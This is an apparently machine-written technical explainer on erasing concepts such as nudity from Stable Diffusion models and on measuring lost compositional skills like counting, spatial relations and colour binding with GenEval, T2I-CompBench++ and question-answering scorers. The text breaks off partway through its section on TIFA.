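# Testing what an image model can still do after a concept has been erased: compositional benchmarks, question answering and preference models

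## Concept erasure and the skills an image model may lose

Concept erasure is a set of techniques for changing a trained text-to-image model, or the way it samples images, so that it no longer generates a chosen concept. The concept may be an artist's style, a person's face, a class of objects or a kind of content such as nudity. Some papers call this unlearning. *VisualErase* (2026) describes the aim as removing the designated concept while preserving everything else the model can generate. Researchers can check removal by prompting for the concept and counting how often it appears. Preservation is harder to check because it includes skills that no single word in a prompt names, such as putting the right colour on the right object.

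In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) give a small example of how erasing a concept can harm a model's output on unrelated prompts. They used various methods to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released image model, and gave each resulting model the prompt "a green banana and a brown dog". The base model (the model before erasure) rendered the scene correctly, but several of the erased models left out an object or let a colour leak from one object to the other.

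### From prompt to image

Stable Diffusion follows the design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues set out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). An autoencoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and can expand a latent back into pixels. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. A denoising network called a U-Net generates the image, working only on latents, which takes much less computation than working on pixels.

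During training, the procedure takes the latent of a real picture, adds random noise $\epsilon$ to it, and asks the U-Net to predict that noise:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $t$ indicates how much noise it contains, and $c$ is the encoded prompt. Generation starts from a latent of pure noise. At each of a fixed number of steps, the U-Net predicts the noise in the latent and the sampler removes a little of it. The decoder then turns the final latent into an image in one pass.

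The prompt enters this loop through the text encoder, which in Stable Diffusion comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one vector for each. Each vector also depends on the token's context, so in "a green banana" the vector for "banana" can include information about "green".

Cross-attention layers inside the U-Net then connect these vectors to places in the picture. Each location in the latent produces a query $q$. Two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, turn each token vector $c_j$ into a key $k_j = W_k c_j$ and a value $v_j = W_v c_j$. The layer's output at that location is

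$$\sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The weight $a_j$ measures how much that patch of the picture draws on word $j$, and plotting $a_j$ over all locations gives a map for the word. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) displays such maps for "bear" and "bird" at successive denoising steps. In Stable Diffusion the layers sit at several resolutions, from 64 down to 8, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) lists them.

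In the banana and dog example, the map for "green" has to cover the same area as the map for "banana" and stay off the dog. No separate part of the model records which adjective belongs to which noun. The pairing depends on the token vectors and the two matrices, which many erasure methods edit.

Two settings at sampling time also matter for any comparison. The guidance scale $\alpha$ controls how strongly the prompt pulls on the image. At each step the U-Net predicts the noise twice, with the prompt and without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

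$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right]$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the prediction with the prompt; in practice users set $\alpha$ well above 1. The seed is the number that fixes the starting noise, so a tester can run the base model and the erased model from identical noise. The same model with the same prompt, settings and seed gives the same image. For their visual comparisons, Komaei Koma and colleagues use the same seed across all methods for each prompt and different seeds for different prompts, so that the results don't depend on a single starting noise.

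Newer models have the same overall architecture but larger components. SDXL (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) has a U-Net three times larger than that of earlier Stable Diffusion versions, and a second text encoder. However, most measurements of erasure come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5.

### What erasure is for, and what each method changes

Image models learn from very large, loosely filtered collections of web images, which include artists' work and pornography, and they learn to reproduce both. Retraining on filtered data takes a lot of computation and removes only some of the unwanted content. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours, and that the model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on 4,703 test prompts, compared with 796 for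 version 1.4. Filtering the output takes little computation, but anyone who has the model's code can switch the filter off. Editing the model's weights avoids both problems, at least in principle.

Most methods redirect the unwanted concept to a harmless stand-in, or anchor. *SELECT* (2025) writes the general problem as a search for a weight change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(c_t), f_W(a)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(C_r), f_W(C_r)\big)$$

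where $f_W$ is the behaviour of the model with weights $W$, $c_t$ is the target, $a$ the anchor, $C_r$ the set of other concepts and $D$ a measure of difference. The first term removes and the second preserves. The methods differ in which weights they let $\Delta$ touch, and in how seriously they take the second term.

Closed-form editing solves for new matrices in one step, with no training loop. UCE, from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaces $W_k$ and $W_v$ in the cross-attention layers. For a set $E$ of concepts to edit and a set $P$ to protect, it finds the matrix $W$ that minimises

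$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

$v_i^*$ is the old output for "art" when erasing an artist, and the old output for an empty prompt when erasing nudity. The edit takes less than a minute. According to the survey by Kim and Qi (2025), *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, RECE also searches for embeddings that still make the model generate the erased concept and erases those too, again in closed form.

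Fine-tuning of the denoiser changes the U-Net by gradient descent. ESD, the method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, trains the network to predict

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\right]$$

when the prompt names the concept $c$. Here $\theta^*$ are the frozen original weights, $x_t$ is the noisy image and $\eta$ sets the strength. This is the guidance formula with its sign reversed, so the model learns to steer away from what it used to steer towards. The variant ESD-x tunes only cross-attention and acts mainly when the prompt names the concept. ESD-u tunes the other layers and acts everywhere, which is why its inventors prefer it for nudity. SalUn first finds the weights that matter most for the unwanted concept and retrains those to associate it with safe images. EraseDiff treats erasure and the preservation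 of everything else as one constrained optimisation problem. Scissorhands picks the weights to scrub by connection sensitivity, a measure of how much each connection matters to the data that the model should forget.

SPM and RECELER keep the original network and attach small trained modules. SPM's module is a one-dimensional adapter that users can move between models. According to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), RECELER inserts lightweight erasers into the cross-attention layers, trains them against adversarial prompts, and adds a penalty that confines their effect to the part of the image where the concept appears.

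MACE combines fine-tuning with closed-form editing. It trains a small adapter for each of up to 100 concepts, then merges them all into the weights with a closed-form step. Kim and Qi classify it as closed-form editing, while Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) classify it as fine-tuning in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.

Training the text encoder changes the vectors the U-Net receives but not the U-Net itself. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, which generates adversarial prompts during training and trains the encoder to resist them. It modifies the encoder rather than the U-Net because attacks then succeeded less often. SafeCLIP trains on matched safe and unsafe texts and images, and pulls the unsafe embeddings towards their safe counterparts.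 *Distorting Embedding Space for Safety* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) introduces DES, which pairs each unsafe prompt with the safe prompt least similar to it, subtracts a "nudity" direction from the safe vector, and trains the encoder to map the unsafe prompt to the result. A second loss keeps safe prompts near their original vectors, and the training takes 90 seconds.

Steering at sampling time leaves the model's weights unchanged. SLD adds a safety term to the guidance formula so that each denoising step moves away from unsafe content. SAFREE detects tokens close to the unwanted concept and projects them out of the prompt's embedding before the U-Net uses it.

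Komaei Koma and colleagues also test five methods that appear less often elsewhere. FMN fine-tunes cross-attention to suppress attention to the concept. RACE trains the U-Net against adversarial attacks. EAP looks for the concepts that an erasure would damage most and protects them. ACE aims to block the concept in image editing as well as in generation. ResAlign tries to make an erasure survive later fine-tuning. It has one variant that favours utility (ResAlign-u) and one that favours safety (ResAlign-s).

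### What the model should keep

Retained capability is what a model can still do after erasure on prompts that do not ask for the erased concept, compared with the base model under the same settings. Erasure scores do not measure this because, as Komaei Koma and colleagues point out, a model that returns a black image for every prompt erases the concept perfectly but is useless.

Much of the existing work on preservation asks whether the model can still draw other things, especially close neighbours of the target: whether the loss of one painter takes similar painters with it. That is a fair question, but a model can pass that test and still fail on the banana and the dog. It may draw bananas, dogs, green things and brown things perfectly well one at a time and lose the ability to put them together as the prompt asks. The skills at issue here are of this second sort, along with two that demand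 fine detail:

- Counting: "three golden retrievers" should give three dogs.
- Spatial relations: a dog to the left of a banana, or behind it.
- Attribute binding: the green goes on the banana and the brown on the dog.
- Text rendering: a sign that should read "OPEN" has those four letters, legible and in order.
- Anatomy: people have the right number of fingers and limbs, joined in the right places.

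The first three make up most of what researchers mean by compositional skill. Anatomy deserves separate attention because nudity is the most common erasure target, and a method that suppresses naked bodies could plausibly make the model worse at drawing bodies in general.

Prompts that name both the erased concept and one the model should keep are a harder case. Dai (2026), in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*, erases "car" and asks for a yellow car and a green tree. One earlier method removes the car but applies its yellow to the tree. The correct image is presumably a green tree alone, but this is debatable, so the main benchmark comparisons leave such prompts out.

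### FID and CLIP score

Papers on erasure have mostly measured preservation with FID and CLIP score. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists which of these metrics were used for twelve earlier methods. Ten were evaluated with both, SalUn with only FID, and SafeR-CLIP, a successor of SafeCLIP, with only CLIP score.

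FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, takes two sets of images. In this field one set usually comes from the model, given captions from the COCO photo collection, and the other consists of real photographs. An image classifier called Inception converts every image into a feature vector. The calculation then summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its vectors, and measures the distance between the two summaries:

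$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID means that the generated images, as a set, are more like the reference images. The formula doesn't use the prompts, so FID stays the same even if every generated image is paired with the wrong caption. It also needs thousands of images, so it can't meaningfully score a single picture of a banana and a dog.

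CLIP score does use the prompt. CLIP's image encoder turns the image $I$ into one vector and its text encoder turns the whole prompt $P$ into another, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, up to a scaling factor $w$:

$$\mathrm{CLIP\ score}(I, P) = w \cdot \max\big(\cos(E_{\text{image}}(I), E_{\text{text}}(P)),\, 0\big)$$

Testers average the CLIP score over many prompts, and higher is better. Scores from different papers can't be compared directly, partly because they are scaled differently and partly because the prompts differ. Unedited Stable Diffusion, for example, scores 31.32 in the UCE paper, 26.5 in Yousaf and colleagues' paper and 0.247 in Komaei Koma and colleagues' paper. When a method has altered the model's own text encoder, testers must compute the score with an untouched copy of CLIP.

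CLIP score turns the whole prompt into a single vector before comparing it with the image. The banana prompt has at least four requirements: there must be a banana and a dog, the banana must be green, and the dog must be brown. A picture of a brown banana and a green dog contains every object and colour in the prompt, and no step in the formula checks which colour is on which object. The score may well drop a little for this picture, but this is not guaranteed, and a drop would not show which requirement failed. Yousaf and colleagues show a case where the wrong images score higher than the right ones.

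FID and CLIP score both worsen when erasure badly damages a model. In the UCE paper, erasing 100 artists moves FID from 14.49 to 15.09 and CLIP score from 31.32 to 30.08, while erasing 500 changes them to 72.40 and 21.06. A bad result on either is therefore informative, but a model may have lost the ability to count even when both are good.

Other tests check the prompt's contents more directly. GenEval runs an object detector over each image to check which objects appear, how many there are, and their colours and positions. T2I-CompBench++ separately scores categories of composition such as colour, shape, texture, spatial relations and number, using an automatic evaluator suited to each. TIFA turns the prompt into questions ("what colour is the banana?") and has a visual question answering (VQA) model answer them from the image. Reward models such as ImageReward learn from human choices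 between images to predict which image people would prefer for a prompt. For written text, testers run a text-recognition program on the image and compare its output with the requested string. For anatomy, trained detectors or human raters look for malformed hands, faces and limbs.

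## Testing objects, counts, colours and positions with GenEval and T2I-CompBench

To test an erasure with GenEval or T2I-CompBench++, researchers generate images from the benchmark's fixed list of prompts with both the base model and the erased one, then compare the scores in each category. The two benchmarks test many of the same abilities, but they differ in how strictly they score images and which vision model they use to do it. Both differences affect how much damage an erasure appears to have done.

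### GenEval's prompts

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) defines six tasks, each with a sentence template that a script fills at random. The objects come from the 80 categories of COCO, on which the best object detectors train, so the detector should know every object a prompt names. There are ten colours, excluding grey because grey objects tend to look black or white, which would make the prompts ambiguous. The numbers are two, three and four, and the positions are above, below, left of and right of. Removing duplicates left 553 prompts.

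| Task | Example prompt | Prompts | Score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | GenEval's agreement with human raters | Raters' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | a photo of a backpack | 80 | 0.98 | 95% | 99% |
| Two objects | a photo of a baseball bat and a fork | 99 | 0.36 | 80% | 87% |
| Counting | a photo of three apples | 80 | 0.35 | 82% | 90% |
| Colours | a photo of a blue carrot | 94 | 0.73 | 81% | 85% |
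| Position | a photo of a toothbrush below a pizza | 100 | 0.01 | 82% | 80% |
| Attribute binding | a photo of a white toilet and a red apple | 100 | 0.07 | 80% | 85% |

The tester generates four images per prompt, 2,212 in all, with the model's default settings. Each image either passes or fails. A task's score is the share of its images that pass, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the six task scores.

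### From picture to verdict

The detector is Mask2Former, also trained on COCO. For each image it returns a list of objects, each with a label, a bounding box, a mask that follows the object's outline, and a confidence between 0 and 1. GenEval normally ignores objects with a confidence below 0.3. In the single-object and two-object tasks, an image passes if the remaining list includes every object the prompt names. Extra objects don't affect the result, so an image of three books and two laptops passes for the prompt "a photo of a book and a laptop".

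Counting needs an exact match, which makes the confidence threshold matter much more. For the prompt "a photo of three apples", a model might draw three apples with one half hidden. The detector might then return four "apple" boxes with confidences of 0.97, 0.95, 0.71 and 0.38, where the last is a stray box around part of an apple. At a threshold of 0.3 the count is four. Ghosh and colleagues noticed that the detector often produces surplus boxes when several objects of one kind appear together, so they raised the threshold to 0.9 for counting. That leaves only two apples, so the image fails and GenEval records the reason, though a person would probably have accepted the picture. If two of the prompt's other three images pass, "three apples" contributes two passes to the 320 images of the counting task.

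The higher threshold is still the better choice overall because it raised Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) from 0.37 to 0.65 on the counting images. But the result for any single picture is rough, and errors are most likely when objects are crowded or overlapping.

To check colours, GenEval crops the image to the object's box and uses the mask to paint everything else grey. CLIP then compares the crop with phrases such as "a photo of a green banana", with one set of phrases for each of ten colours, and GenEval assigns the object the closest colour. The prompt from the previous section, a green banana and a brown dog, fits the template of the attribute binding task. A picture of a brown banana and a green dog would pass the two-object task but fail attribute binding. Cropping and masking account for nearly all of the method's agreement with human raters.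 When Ghosh and colleagues gave CLIP the whole image instead, kappa on the binding task was 0.01, compared with 0.49 for the full procedure and 0.65 between two human raters. The whole image contains both colours, which is also why CLIP score struggles with binding. As with CLIP score, the tester should use an untouched copy of CLIP.

For position, GenEval compares the centres of the two boxes and requires a minimum gap. Object B is to the right of object A if

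$$x_B > x_A + 0.1\,(w_A + w_B)$$

where $x$ is the horizontal centre of a box and $w$ its width. The other three directions work the same way. Ghosh and colleagues added the gap because people don't describe two merged objects as left and right of each other.

GenEval's position and attribute binding tasks both require two objects to be present. An erased model that has begun to leave objects out will lose points on these tasks and on the two-object task, although it may bind colours as well as before when both objects appear. GenEval records why each image failed, so a tester can tell missing objects from wrong colours. To compare colour binding in the base and erased models, the tester can calculate the share of images with correct colours among those that contain both objects.

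Komaei Koma and colleagues ran GenEval on erased models but reported only five of its six tasks, so their averages are not comparable with published overall scores. They left out attribute binding, the task that corresponds to their own banana and dog example. Their base model also scores a little differently from the published Stable Diffusion 1.4 (0.281 against 0.35 on counting, for instance), so the only safe comparison is with their own baseline. That baseline scores 0.033 on position, about 13 images out of 400, so the 7.7% gain they list for SPM is one more image.

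### How well GenEval agrees with people

Ghosh and colleagues checked GenEval on 1,200 images: 400 from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 400 from IF-XL and 400 web images that CLIP had retrieved for the prompts. Five people annotated each image. GenEval's results matched the annotators' judgements 83% of the time, compared with 88% agreement between two annotators. On the 860 images where the annotators were unanimous, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. CLIP score reached 80% agreement with the annotators, after the team had picked the best pass mark for each task. It was as good as GenEval or slightly better on single objects, pairs of objects and colours, but reached 73% on counting and 68% on position.

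Some of these percentages overstate how well the judge tells correct images from incorrect ones. If a model almost always fails a task, a judge that marks every picture wrong will agree with people most of the time. The same problem arises when a model almost always succeeds. On single objects, GenEval's agreement is 95% but its kappa is about 0, because nearly every image was correct.

GenEval has a larger problem when used on recent models. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) took images that eight models had generated from the GenEval prompts, asked three people to judge each one, and compared the share that people accepted with GenEval's score.

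| Model | GenEval score (%) | Accepted by people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, because the generated images have changed while the detector used to judge them has stayed the same. One of their examples is "a dining table". COCO's photographs usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. Stable Diffusion 2.1 draws one like that, and the detector recognises it. Bagel, a 2025 model, draws a table that the detector labels as a bench, so GenEval counts the dining table as missing.

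*EPIC* (2026) found something similar. It introduces a method, built on the FLUX.2-klein-9B model, that checks a generated image against the prompt and repairs it. GPT-5.5 reviewed the 227 resulting images that GenEval failed and judged 190 of them correct, including 35 of the 41 counting failures and 32 of the 36 position failures. One of the failed images was for "a photo of three apples", which GenEval rejected because its detector counted only two. The reviewer was itself a model, and it saw only the failures, so the review doesn't measure how many bad images GenEval passes. But it suggests that most of the failures GenEval still reports for a strong current model are mistakes.

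This matters less for erasure research, because most of the work uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which are closer to version 2.1 than to anything further down the table. The gap for version 2.1 is about two points, but that is a net figure. If GenEval misjudges something like one image in six and the total is still nearly right, the wrong passes and wrong failures must be cancelling out, and they may not cancel in the same way after an erasure. All three human studies in this section (two on GenEval and one on T2I-CompBench++) used unedited models. Ghosh and colleagues note that the detector does badly on clip art and other simple artistic renderings, so an erasure method that makes images less photographic could lower the score even when every object is still present. Looking through a few dozen failed images by hand is a quick way to check for this.

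### GenEval's successors

Recent models also score close to GenEval's maximum. *RAISE* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.94 for a method that refines images over several rounds, with every two-object image correct. A high baseline leaves plenty of room for scores to drop after erasure, but easy prompts don't require a strong model's full ability, so an erasure might do real damage that shows only on harder ones.

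GenEval's counting prompts are easy because they stop at four. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* that Stable Diffusion 3 is more accurate for numbers that appear more often in the captions of LAION-2B, a very large set of web images. Small numbers are more common in those captions.

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 to be harder than GenEval. Its 800 prompts use 40 objects, half of them from outside COCO, and 18 colours, materials and patterns. They also use counts from two to seven and nine relations, including "in front of" and verbs such as "chasing". Each object, attribute, count or relation in a prompt is one atom, and the benchmark has 100 prompts for each number of atoms from three to ten.

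A VQA model replaces the object detector. In this scoring method, which Kamath and colleagues call Soft-TIFA, the VQA model answers one question per atom, and the scorer takes the probability $p_i$ that it gives to the right answer. There are two ways to average over a prompt's $N$ atoms:

$$\text{atom-level} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{prompt-level} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

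Suppose the banana, the dog and the brown fur get 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, but the banana is yellow, so "green" gets 0.05. The atom-level score, an arithmetic mean, is 0.70. The prompt-level score, a geometric mean, is only 0.44 because one low value pulls it down much further. The prompt-level version scores a picture that people accept above one that they reject 94.5% of the time, compared with 91.6% for the original TIFA.

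GenEval 2 is too hard for the models that erasure papers mostly use. By human judgement, Stable Diffusion 2.1 gets only 2.5% of the prompts entirely right, so its score has almost no room to fall after an erasure. Its atom-level score is more usable, at 33.7% by human judgement, although Soft-TIFA overestimates it at 40.8%. The benchmark's difficulty is right for newer models. *EPIC* reports a prompt-level score of 34.2 for FLUX.2-klein-9B, falling from 63 on prompts with three atoms to 17 on prompts with ten. One image per prompt is not enough to measure small differences. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) puts the noise in a single-image score at 1.3 to 2.4 points, depending on the model, and using four images per prompt halves it.

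Another successor, GenEval++, keeps GenEval's approach but, as *DraCo* (2025) describes it, combines the requirements in more complex ways and scores them more strictly.

### T2I-CompBench++ and its evaluators

*T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) is much larger than GenEval and scores images on a continuous scale. It adds 3D spatial relations and numeracy to the six sub-categories of the earlier T2I-CompBench. Each of the eight sub-categories has 700 prompts for training models and 300 for testing them. With ten images per test prompt, a full run takes 3,000 images per sub-category and 24,000 per model, about eleven times as many as GenEval.

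A script or ChatGPT generated most of the prompts. In the colour, shape and texture sets, four in five prompts follow the pattern "a red flower and a yellow vase" and the rest are freer sentences. The test prompts for these sets include 100 adjective-noun pairs that are not in the training prompts. Numeracy prompts specify up to eight objects of one kind, and 70% of them name more than one kind. Prompts in the complex set mix types of attribute, give objects several attributes each, or include more than two objects.

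No single evaluator worked well on every category, so Huang and colleagues chose evaluators for each category by comparing their scores with human ratings. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated images for 25 prompts per sub-category on a scale from one to five. The comparison uses Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Sub-category | Example | Recommended evaluator | Its tau with people | CLIP score's tau |
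|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | a green bench and a red car | BLIP-VQA | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Shape | a rectangular clock and a long bench | BLIP-VQA | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Texture | a rubber ball and a plastic bottle | BLIP-VQA | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 2D spatial | a girl on the left of a horse | UniDet detector | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 3D spatial | a cat in front of a chair | UniDet with depth estimation | 0.31 | 0.22 |
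| Numeracy | one pear and three knives | UniDet detector | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Non-spatial | two things joined by a verb such as "hold" | GPT-4V | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Complex | a room with a blue chair, a black table, and yellow curtains | GPT-4V | 0.51 | 0.07 |

BLIP-VQA is a VQA model that receives one question per object. For the banana and the dog, the questions would be "a green banana?" and "a brown dog?", and the score is the product of the two probabilities of "yes". If those are 0.9 and 0.2, the image gets 0.18. Splitting the prompt matters, because a single question containing the whole prompt has a tau of only 0.46 on colour. The scores are lower than human ones (0.38 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on colour, where people gave 0.65), so they are meaningful only for comparing models.

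T2I-CompBench finds objects with UniDet, a detector trained on four large datasets, including COCO. Its rule for "left of" is stricter than GenEval's. The first object's centre has to be further left, the horizontal distance has to exceed the vertical one, and the boxes can overlap only slightly. A dog 100 pixels to the left of a banana and 150 pixels below it would usually pass in GenEval and fail in T2I-CompBench. For "in front of", the first object has to be nearer according to a depth estimate, and the two boxes have to overlap by more than half of their combined area. This seems too strict as stated. If a small cat sits in front of a large chair and its box is a quarter the size of the chair's, the overlap can't exceed a quarter however well the model draws the scene. That may be part of why the 3D scores agree only loosely with human ones.

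The numeracy score gives partial credit. A prompt that names $n$ kinds of object earns $1/(2n)$ for each kind that appears and another $1/(2n)$ for each kind with the right number. An image with two apples when the prompt asks for three would score 0.5 here and 0 in GenEval. A drop after erasure may therefore come from missing objects or from wrong counts.

The choice of benchmark changes how damaging AdvUnlearn looks. In Komaei Koma and colleagues' tables, it loses 50% of the base model's numeracy score and 52% of its colour score on T2I-CompBench++, but only 8% on counting and 8% on colours on GenEval. The prompts probably explain the difference. GenEval's counting and colour prompts name one kind of object, while T2I-CompBench++ mostly names two or more, and Komaei Koma and colleagues observed that AdvUnlearn tends to ignore the first object when a prompt names several. AdvUnlearn also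 loses 43% on GenEval's two-object task, which fits this explanation. The method seems to have lost the ability to handle two objects at once, which shows up in the numeracy and colour scores on T2I-CompBench++ but mainly in the two-object score on GenEval.

The shape scores also call for caution. Several erasures appear to improve them, UCE by 16% and RECE by 19%, and Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that coarse shape survives erasure better than colour or layout. But shape is also where BLIP-VQA agrees least with people, and the category's adjectives include "big", "small" and "tall", which are hard to judge in a picture of two unrelated objects. There is no obvious reason why erasing nudity would make a model better at drawing rectangular clocks, so the gains more likely come from noise in the evaluator.

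### The non-spatial score

Erasure seems to damage a model's skill at non-spatial relations least. Across the 17 methods that Komaei Koma and colleagues ran on T2I-CompBench++, the average loss is 6.6%, compared with 41.4% for 2D spatial relations. Even EraseDiff, which scores 0.000 on 2D spatial relations, scores 0.197 on non-spatial ones, against 0.308 for the base model. But on GenEval, EraseDiff draws a single named object in under 6% of images, so it seems unlikely that it can still show one thing holding or wearing another.

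The choice of evaluator probably explains this. Huang and colleagues recommend GPT-4V, a multimodal language model from OpenAI, for this category, and name CLIP score as the best of the simpler evaluators. Komaei Koma and colleagues do not name their evaluator, but their figures are almost certainly CLIP scores. Their base value of 0.308 matches the CLIP score that Huang and colleagues published for Stable Diffusion 1.4 (0.3079), while GPT-4V gave the same model 0.77.

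CLIP score barely moves in this category, whatever happens to the images. Across the twelve models in Huang and colleagues' main comparison it runs only from 0.298 to 0.320, and it puts DALL-E 3 (0.300) below Stable Diffusion 1.4, while GPT-4V puts DALL-E 3 far ahead, at 0.92. The clearest case is Composable Diffusion, a technique for combining concepts that often blends its subjects together. Added to Stable Diffusion 2, it changes the non-spatial scores as follows:

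| Judge | Stable Diffusion 2 | With Composable Diffusion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 0.313 | 0.298 | −5% |
| GPT-4V | 0.815 | 0.503 | −38% |
| People | 0.983 | 0.812 | −17% |

People noticed a substantial loss that CLIP score almost missed. GPT-4V overshot by about as much in the other direction.

One problem is that CLIP score stays well above zero even when an image has nothing to do with its prompt. EraseDiff's score of 0.197 gives a rough idea of the floor. If the usable scale runs from there to the base model's 0.308, SalUn, at 0.276, has lost about 29% of that range, compared with a published loss of 10%. Scissorhands has lost nearly 80%, compared with a published 29%. The real floor may be lower, since Komaei Koma and colleagues report that EraseDiff tends to put a generic figure in the middle of the picture, which partly matches many prompts about people.

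The CLIP score's floor also raises scores in the complex category. Without a multimodal model, the complex score is the average of CLIP score, BLIP-VQA and UniDet, and Komaei Koma and colleagues' base value again matches the published one for that average. EraseDiff keeps 0.082 on complex prompts. If its CLIP score there is also around 0.2, that contributes about 0.066, and BLIP-VQA and UniDet add almost nothing.

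Mild erasures may still leave non-spatial relations intact. Human raters gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a score of 0.97 in this category, the highest of the eight, so the model has a lot of ability to preserve. CLIP score can't show whether an erasure preserves it, but a tester who has kept the images can rescore them with a multimodal model. Ideally that model has open weights, because closed models, as Kamath and colleagues warn, change over time and may disappear, which makes results hard to reproduce. Scoring the same images several times is also worthwhile, although Huang and colleagues found little variation when they ran GPT-4V five times on 50 images.

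### What neither benchmark tests

Neither benchmark has a category for written text or checks anatomy. Ghosh and colleagues point out that GenEval can verify the number of people in a picture but not the number of fingers on each hand. The benchmarks also don't measure how well the model draws an object beyond whether the evaluator recognises it, so a dog with a melted face passes if the detector labels it a dog. For this reason, *DynEval* (2026) scores prompt alignment and image quality together, arguing that existing automatic evaluators often miss failures or score them inconsistently.

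The scenes are also simple. GenEval never names more than two kinds of object, and *CompAlign* (2025) criticises T2I-CompBench++ for mostly stopping at two and for spatial relations that lack 3D complexity. The complex and 3D categories in T2I-CompBench++ weaken that criticism a little, but their scores are among the harder ones to interpret.

There is also a gap for nudity erasure, because GenEval leaves people out of its two colour-related tasks and only one of its 80 single-object prompts asks for a person. T2I-CompBench++ has more prompts with people. Its 2D and 3D spatial prompts draw on a list that includes men, women, girls and boys, and verbs like "wear" and "speak to" make people likely in its non-spatial prompts. However, CLIP score handles the non-spatial prompts badly.

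### Which to use

GenEval is the sensible first test for an erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 or 2.1. It needs only 2,212 images per model, its total scores for models of that age are still about right, and it gives a reason for each failure. The tester should run all six tasks, including attribute binding, and report them separately. For position, the 2D spatial category of T2I-CompBench++ is the better test, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 gets position right so rarely on GenEval that the score can barely show a loss. The T2I-CompBench++ category uses 3,000 images and has a higher baseline of about 0.12.

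T2I-CompBench++ is also the better choice for testing materials, several kinds of object at once, numbers above four or people doing things. Its categories are independent, so a tester can run only colour, numeracy and 2D spatial relations, which takes 9,000 images. The non-spatial and complex categories are worth running only with a multimodal model as the judge.

Erasures on FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or newer models need to be tested with GenEval 2, with atom-level and prompt-level scores reported side by side. The original GenEval can still be reported for comparison with older work, but it underrates FLUX.1-dev by ten points even before erasure, so detector error could easily cause a drop of two or three points in its score.

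## Checking a prompt piece by piece with question answering

GenEval only works on prompts built from its templates, because its detector has to recognize every object they name. TIFA (Text-to-Image Faithfulness evaluation with question Answering) can score an image for any prompt, and it covers features such as materials and activities as well as objects. A language model turns the prompt into questions with known answers, a visual question answering (VQA) model answers them from the image, and the score is the share it gets right. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took the idea from methods for checking summaries, which test whether a question-answering model gives the same answers from a summary as from the full text. TIFA uses the prompt in place of the summary and the image in place of the full text.

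### From prompt to score

Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3 instructions with 15 worked examples. GPT-3 first lists the elements of the prompt (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and short phrases) and assigns each to one of 12 categories. It then writes two questions per element: a yes/no question whose answer should be "yes", and a multiple-choice question whose answer is the element itself. For "A photo of three dogs", the element "three" gives "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", with the choices 1, 2, 3 and 4.

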